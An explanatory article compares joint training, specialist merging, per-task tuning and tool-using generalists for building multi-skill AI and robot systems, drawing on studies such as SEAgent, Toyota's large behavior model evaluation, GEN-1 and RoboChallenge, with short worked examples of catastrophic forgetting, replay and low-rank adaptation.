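NVIDIA trained its language models on a broad mixture of tasks, while DeepSeek trained specialists and merged them. Robot developers often train one broad network and then tune a copy for each job. A general model can also call specialist programs for part of the work. All four designs can produce a system with many skills, but they differ in how developers add a new skill, what the system costs to run, and how it fails.

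| Design | Adding a skill | Cost of running it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | Add the task to the mixture and train again | One network | Tasks interfere, or the agent never finds a rare reward |
| Specialists merged into one network | Train another specialist and repeat the merger | One network | The specialists' habits clash, or the copy is worse than they were |
| Broad base tuned for each task | Tune another copy | One network at a time, with many in storage | The system loads the wrong copy, or tuning damages a skill |
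| General model with specialist tools | Connect another tool | The general model plus each tool it uses | The model picks the wrong tool or trusts a bad result |

### Training specialists before the generalist

*SEAgent* compared joint training with merging, using an agent that looks at screenshots and works with a mouse and keyboard. The agent started from UI-TARS, a 7-billion-parameter model, and the study covered five applications: the code editor VS Code, the image editor GIMP, the media player VLC, and the office programs Writer and Impress. One language model wrote practice tasks of increasing difficulty. Another judged from the screenshots which of the agent's steps had helped, and its judgements were used as rewards.

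| Agent | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.3 |
| One agent, reinforcement learning in all five applications | 30.6 |
| Five specialists, each tested in its own application | 32.2 |
| One agent that imitates the specialists | 27.9 |
| The same agent after joint reinforcement learning | 34.5 |

The developers merged the specialists by training a fresh UI-TARS model to imitate 3,500 of the specialists' successful attempts. After imitation alone, the model scored about four points below the specialists. Joint practice then raised its score by nearly seven points, and the final agent beat the specialists in all five applications.

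One likely reason is that the merged agent began joint training with some skill in every application. In Writer, the original model succeeded in about 4% of tasks and the merged agent in 20%, so the merged agent had much more successful behaviour to build on. The specialists had also explored separately, without interference from the other applications.

The differences are small, though. The published percentages imply a test of 136 tasks, so the final agent completed about three more tasks per run than the specialists, and the specialists about two more than the agent trained jointly from the start. People succeeded in 74.5% of the same tasks. The final agent had more training, since it benefited from the five specialists' practice and then practised further itself. Some of its lead over direct joint training may come from that extra training rather than from the order of the stages.

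Merging specialists can also fail badly. In *MyoDex* (2023), a simulated hand driven by muscles learned 14 tasks, and a policy trained jointly on all of them succeeded more than twice as often as a student that copied separate experts. The hand has more muscles than it needs, so different patterns of effort can produce the same movement. For example, two opposing muscles that pull with strengths of 0.3 and 0.2 give the same net force as 0.9 and 0.8. Experts trained separately can settle on different patterns, and the student then has to learn several incompatible ones. SEAgent's specialists were less free to diverge because they all started from the same trained model.

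### Tuning a broad base for each job

Most broad robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and an instruction and produce movements. Developers have often tuned them for one task at a time. *RoboCat* (2023), for instance, tuned its generalist separately for each new task and tested each copy only on that task.

The most careful test of this approach is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM Team, 2025), which compared a broad policy with single-task ones. The broad policy learned by imitation from about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including demonstrations of more than 500 of the institute's own tasks. Each single-task policy learned from scratch, using only demonstrations of its own task. In the real-world trials, the policies ran in random order, and the testers didn't know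 which one was controlling the robot.

Without further tuning, the broad policy did about as well as the single-task policies in simulation but worse on real robots under normal conditions. The researchers later found an error in how they had scaled its training data, which may have held it back. After tuning on the same demonstrations that the single-task policies used, the broad policy outperformed them on average, on tasks from its original training and on new ones.

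The tuned copies' advantage over single-task policies was largest when test conditions changed. On 16 familiar tasks in simulation, the copies were significantly better on three under normal conditions and on ten under altered ones. They also needed less data. On a new set of long simulated tasks, they matched the single-task policies with less than 30% of the demonstrations. In a real-world test of setting a breakfast table, a copy tuned on 15% of the demonstrations beat a single-task policy trained on all of them.

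But tuning sometimes made performance worse. On a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the tuned copy succeeded only 33.5% of the time, much less often than the broad policy it came from. In 89 of 200 attempts, the robot never left its starting position.

### GEN-1's 99%

Generalist AI, a robotics company, reports much higher success rates for its own broad model. According to Generalist AI's *GEN-1* (2026), the model's pretraining used more than half a million hours of recordings from people wearing low-cost devices, and no robot data at all. The company then used about one hour of robot data for each task. Its published success rates, in percent, are:

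| Task | Earlier design without pretraining | GEN-0, the previous model | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2 | 50 | 99 |
| Folding boxes | 13 | 81 | 99 |
| Packing phones | 42 | 62 | 99 |
| Average | 19 | 64 | 99 |

The company also reports that GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models, and packs a phone in 15.5 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0. At 12.1 seconds per box, a failure rate of 1% would mean about three failures an hour.

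These figures come from the company's own tests, and the averages cover just three tasks. Generalist AI acknowledges that GEN-1 doesn't reach such rates on every task the company has tried. The improvement over GEN-0 can't all be credited to broader pretraining, because the company added reinforcement learning, human guidance and new methods of choosing actions at the same time.

Success rates can be much lower on a fixed list of tasks. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on 20,000 hours of robot data, then trained it on 130 demonstrations of each of 100 tasks. The model succeeded in 16.9% of real-world attempts on average, compared with 13.0% for the strongest rival. The two companies' robots, tasks and data differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that GEN-1's 99% reflects what a developer can achieve on selected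 tasks rather than how a broad robot policy performs on an arbitrary one.

A model's measured success rate also depends on who runs the test. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RoboChallenge*, found that a model's developers could raise its success rate by placing objects where it tended to do well, even while the placement looked random. In the RoboChallenge benchmark, testers instead matched the scene to a reference image.

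### One generalist or a set of copies?

Generalist AI has not said whether a single set of weights performs all the tasks it demonstrated. It refers to task-specific data and tuning, and says that GEN-1 adapts to a new task and a new robot body at the same time. This suggests a separately tuned copy of the model for each task. If so, the reliable robots run specialists tuned from a shared generalist base. The company gives no success rates for the base model alone.

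Yakefu and colleagues tested both generalists and specialists on 30 tabletop tasks with four types of real robot. They took π0.5, the broad policy that Korniak and colleagues improved with reinforcement learning, and compared versions tuned for single tasks with versions tuned on many tasks together. They also tested π0, the predecessor of π0.5.

| Base policy | Tuned separately for each task | Tuned jointly for each type of robot |
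|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 43% | 18% |
| π0 | 28% | 9% |

The jointly tuned π0.5 failed all ten attempts on 15 of the 30 tasks, compared with seven tasks for the separately tuned copies. Successes at placing shoes on a rack fell from nine in ten with separate tuning to none with joint tuning.

However, the separate copies learned from all the available demonstrations, up to 1,000 per task, while the joint versions had about 50 per task. Different people also tuned the two kinds of model. So the results don't show how much of the gap comes from combining the tasks, and the shortage of data could account for much of it. On four tasks, including opening a drawer and clearing a table, the joint version of π0.5 did better despite having less data. Yakefu and colleagues see its overall performance as an encouraging sign for generalists.

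A set of copies also needs something to choose between them. RoboChallenge users know in advance which task comes next, so they can load the right copy, but a household robot gets no such notice. If a program picks the right copy 95% of the time, each copy succeeds 99% of the time, and a wrong copy always fails, the system succeeds 94% of the time. When a request combines several skills, the robot must also switch copies partway through, from a position that the next copy may not have encountered in training.

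None of this matters much for a factory that packs phones all day, so a copy tuned for that job is the sensible choice there, but it is a poorer choice for a robot that has to handle whatever people ask.

### Adding a skill without losing the old ones

Fine-tuning a network on a new task changes weights that its old skills depend on. If the training data include nothing from the old tasks, nothing corrects the damage, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. This is a form of interference. Tasks trained jointly can also interfere with each other, but the network keeps training on the ones that are getting worse.

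Suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, which both start at 0. The old task uses only w₁, and the new one uses both:

old loss = w₁²

new loss = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

At the start, the old loss is 0. Training only on the new task moves both weights equally, to 0.5 each, which brings the new loss to 0 but raises the old loss to 0.25. Setting w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 would make both losses 0, but training on the new task alone doesn't favor this solution, because the new loss is 0 in both cases.

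*Replay* mixes old data into the new training. In the example, minimising the sum of the two losses leads to the better solution. Replay can therefore do more than trade old skills against new ones, provided the network can perform both. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a robot model tuned only on robot data, and gives replay as one reason a rival model did better on some tests. The rival had kept training on internet data alongside robot data, though it had also started with more internet data.

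Replay doesn't guarantee that a model keeps all its old abilities. SIMA 2, for example, lost some of Gemini's ability in science even though its training included ordinary Gemini data. Each old task also gets fewer replayed examples as skills accumulate. If a tenth of each batch of 1,024 examples is old data from 200 tasks, each old task gets about one example every two batches. A developer who downloads someone else's model may not have its training data to replay.

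Another approach is to freeze the old weights and train a small number of new ones. In the example, freezing w₁ at 0 and training only w₂ also gives the better solution. A common version, called *low-rank adaptation*, works on a layer's weight matrix W. It leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

new layer = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B is 4,096 × 32 and A is 32 × 4,096, together they contain 262,144 weights, or 1.6% as many. Storing a thousand skills this way would take about as much space as 16 full copies of the layer.

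Switching off the added weights restores the old network exactly, so the old skills are preserved. However, the system again has to identify which skill it needs, because new weights left on during an old task can change how it performs that task. The small module may also be unable to represent a skill that differs a lot from anything in the base. And because the base stays frozen, practice at the new task can't improve the old skills.

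Even a small change of surroundings can call for new training. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026) describes a robot competition whose final kept the tasks and type of robot from the previous stage but slightly changed the lighting, camera calibration and table geometry. One team's existing policy did much worse there than versions tuned on a small set of recordings from the site. But tuning on so little data risked erasing useful behaviour learned from the larger original dataset. To limit this, the team tested successive versions on recordings it had kept out of training and used the results to choose among them. This helps a developer stop before the damage is severe but doesn't prevent it, whereas replay or frozen weights can.

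### A general model with specialist help

Connecting a tool to a general model adds an ability without changing any weights, so the model forgets nothing. One example of this division of labour is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), where general-purpose models reasoned and wrote code to design proteins, a task normally done by specialised biology models.

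In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied amino acid sequences intended to fold into those shapes and helped choose which candidates to test. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng, reports that 35 of the 322 tested designs (10.9%) showed binding, including at least one for each target.

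Ifeng compares this with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The two rates come from separate experiments, so they don't establish which system is better. The 10.9% also doesn't measure GPT-6.2's ability alone, since the specialised models may have improved weak designs or filtered them out. Running the same specialised models on shapes from another source would show how much GPT-6.2 contributed.

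The general models needed less help in other tests. In a second laboratory experiment, they redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and 128 of the 182 new sequences showed binding. This is easier than designing a new binder because the original nanobodies already attached to their targets. On MotifBench, a computer test of designing proteins around a given structural feature, 43.7% of designs by an unreleased OpenAI model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. As general models improve, they can thus take over some tasks from specialist models, and the best division of work between them may change with each new model.

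The main drawbacks of this design are that it takes more time and computation. A large model that takes ten seconds to decide is fast enough for protein design, where the laboratory work takes far longer, but too slow to catch a falling cup. Leaving the controls to a smaller, faster agent, as Google DeepMind did with SIMA 2, avoids some of the delay. Errors can also pass from one part to another. If a specialist tool returns a plausible but wrong answer, the general model needs the subject knowledge that the tool was supposed to make unnecessary in order to detect the error.

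### Imitation first, or practice from the start?

With either design, developers also have to decide how much an agent should learn by imitation before it learns from reward. Vedder (2026), in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robots to follow the path of language models, with large-scale pretraining by imitation followed by reinforcement learning in simulation.

Vedder argues that imitation, which trains a network only to match recordings, rewards confident guesses even when the network lacks the information to answer. Because the network learns without acting, it can also treat something that accompanies a good action as the cause of that action. Reinforcement learning scores the whole attempt by its outcome, which exposes such mistakes. Vedder credits this with making language models much more reliable at mathematics and programming.

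Robot developers currently improve reliability largely by having people correct the robot's mistakes, much as Parisotto and colleagues' Atari teachers corrected their student. Vedder considers it impractical to do this for every new task. The proposed alternative is to recreate real situations in a conventional simulator, let the robot practise there, and transfer the result to the real world. Practice in simulation is cheap and fast, and failed attempts don't damage anything.

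Simulators only approximate the real world. A simulated towel doesn't fold quite like a real one, whereas a language model that practises arithmetic faces the same arithmetic in use. Timothy B. Lee, in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026), notes that the robotics company Figure trained a walking policy in simulation and transferred it unchanged to a real robot. The same strategy has worked less well for many other tasks. Soft materials are a particular concern because robots already handle them badly. In RoboChallenge, the tested models succeeded in 8% of attempts at tasks with deformable objects, compared with 22% of attempts overall.

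Hansen and colleagues favour starting reinforcement learning much earlier, as Newt did after only a few demonstrations of each task, because a cloned policy is limited by the quality of the demonstrations it copies. That is a strong reason not to stop at imitation, and Vedder doesn't propose to. They disagree about how long imitation should last, and whether reinforcement learning should build most of an agent's skills or mainly make existing ones reliable.

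Player-1's poor results without recordings of human play are good evidence that some imitation should come first. Yet a long imitation stage for each task may be unnecessary. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) reports that PPO could train a pretrained robot policy without another round of imitation. GEN-1 offers some support for both imitation and learning from experience. The company says the model started from imitation and then learned from experience to work faster than its demonstrations.

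The two methods can also alternate, as they did in SEAgent. In both SEAgent and Newt, the generalist first imitated specialists that had already done much of the trial and error. Robot developers can avoid this trial and error by using human demonstrations, but only for tasks that people can demonstrate well.
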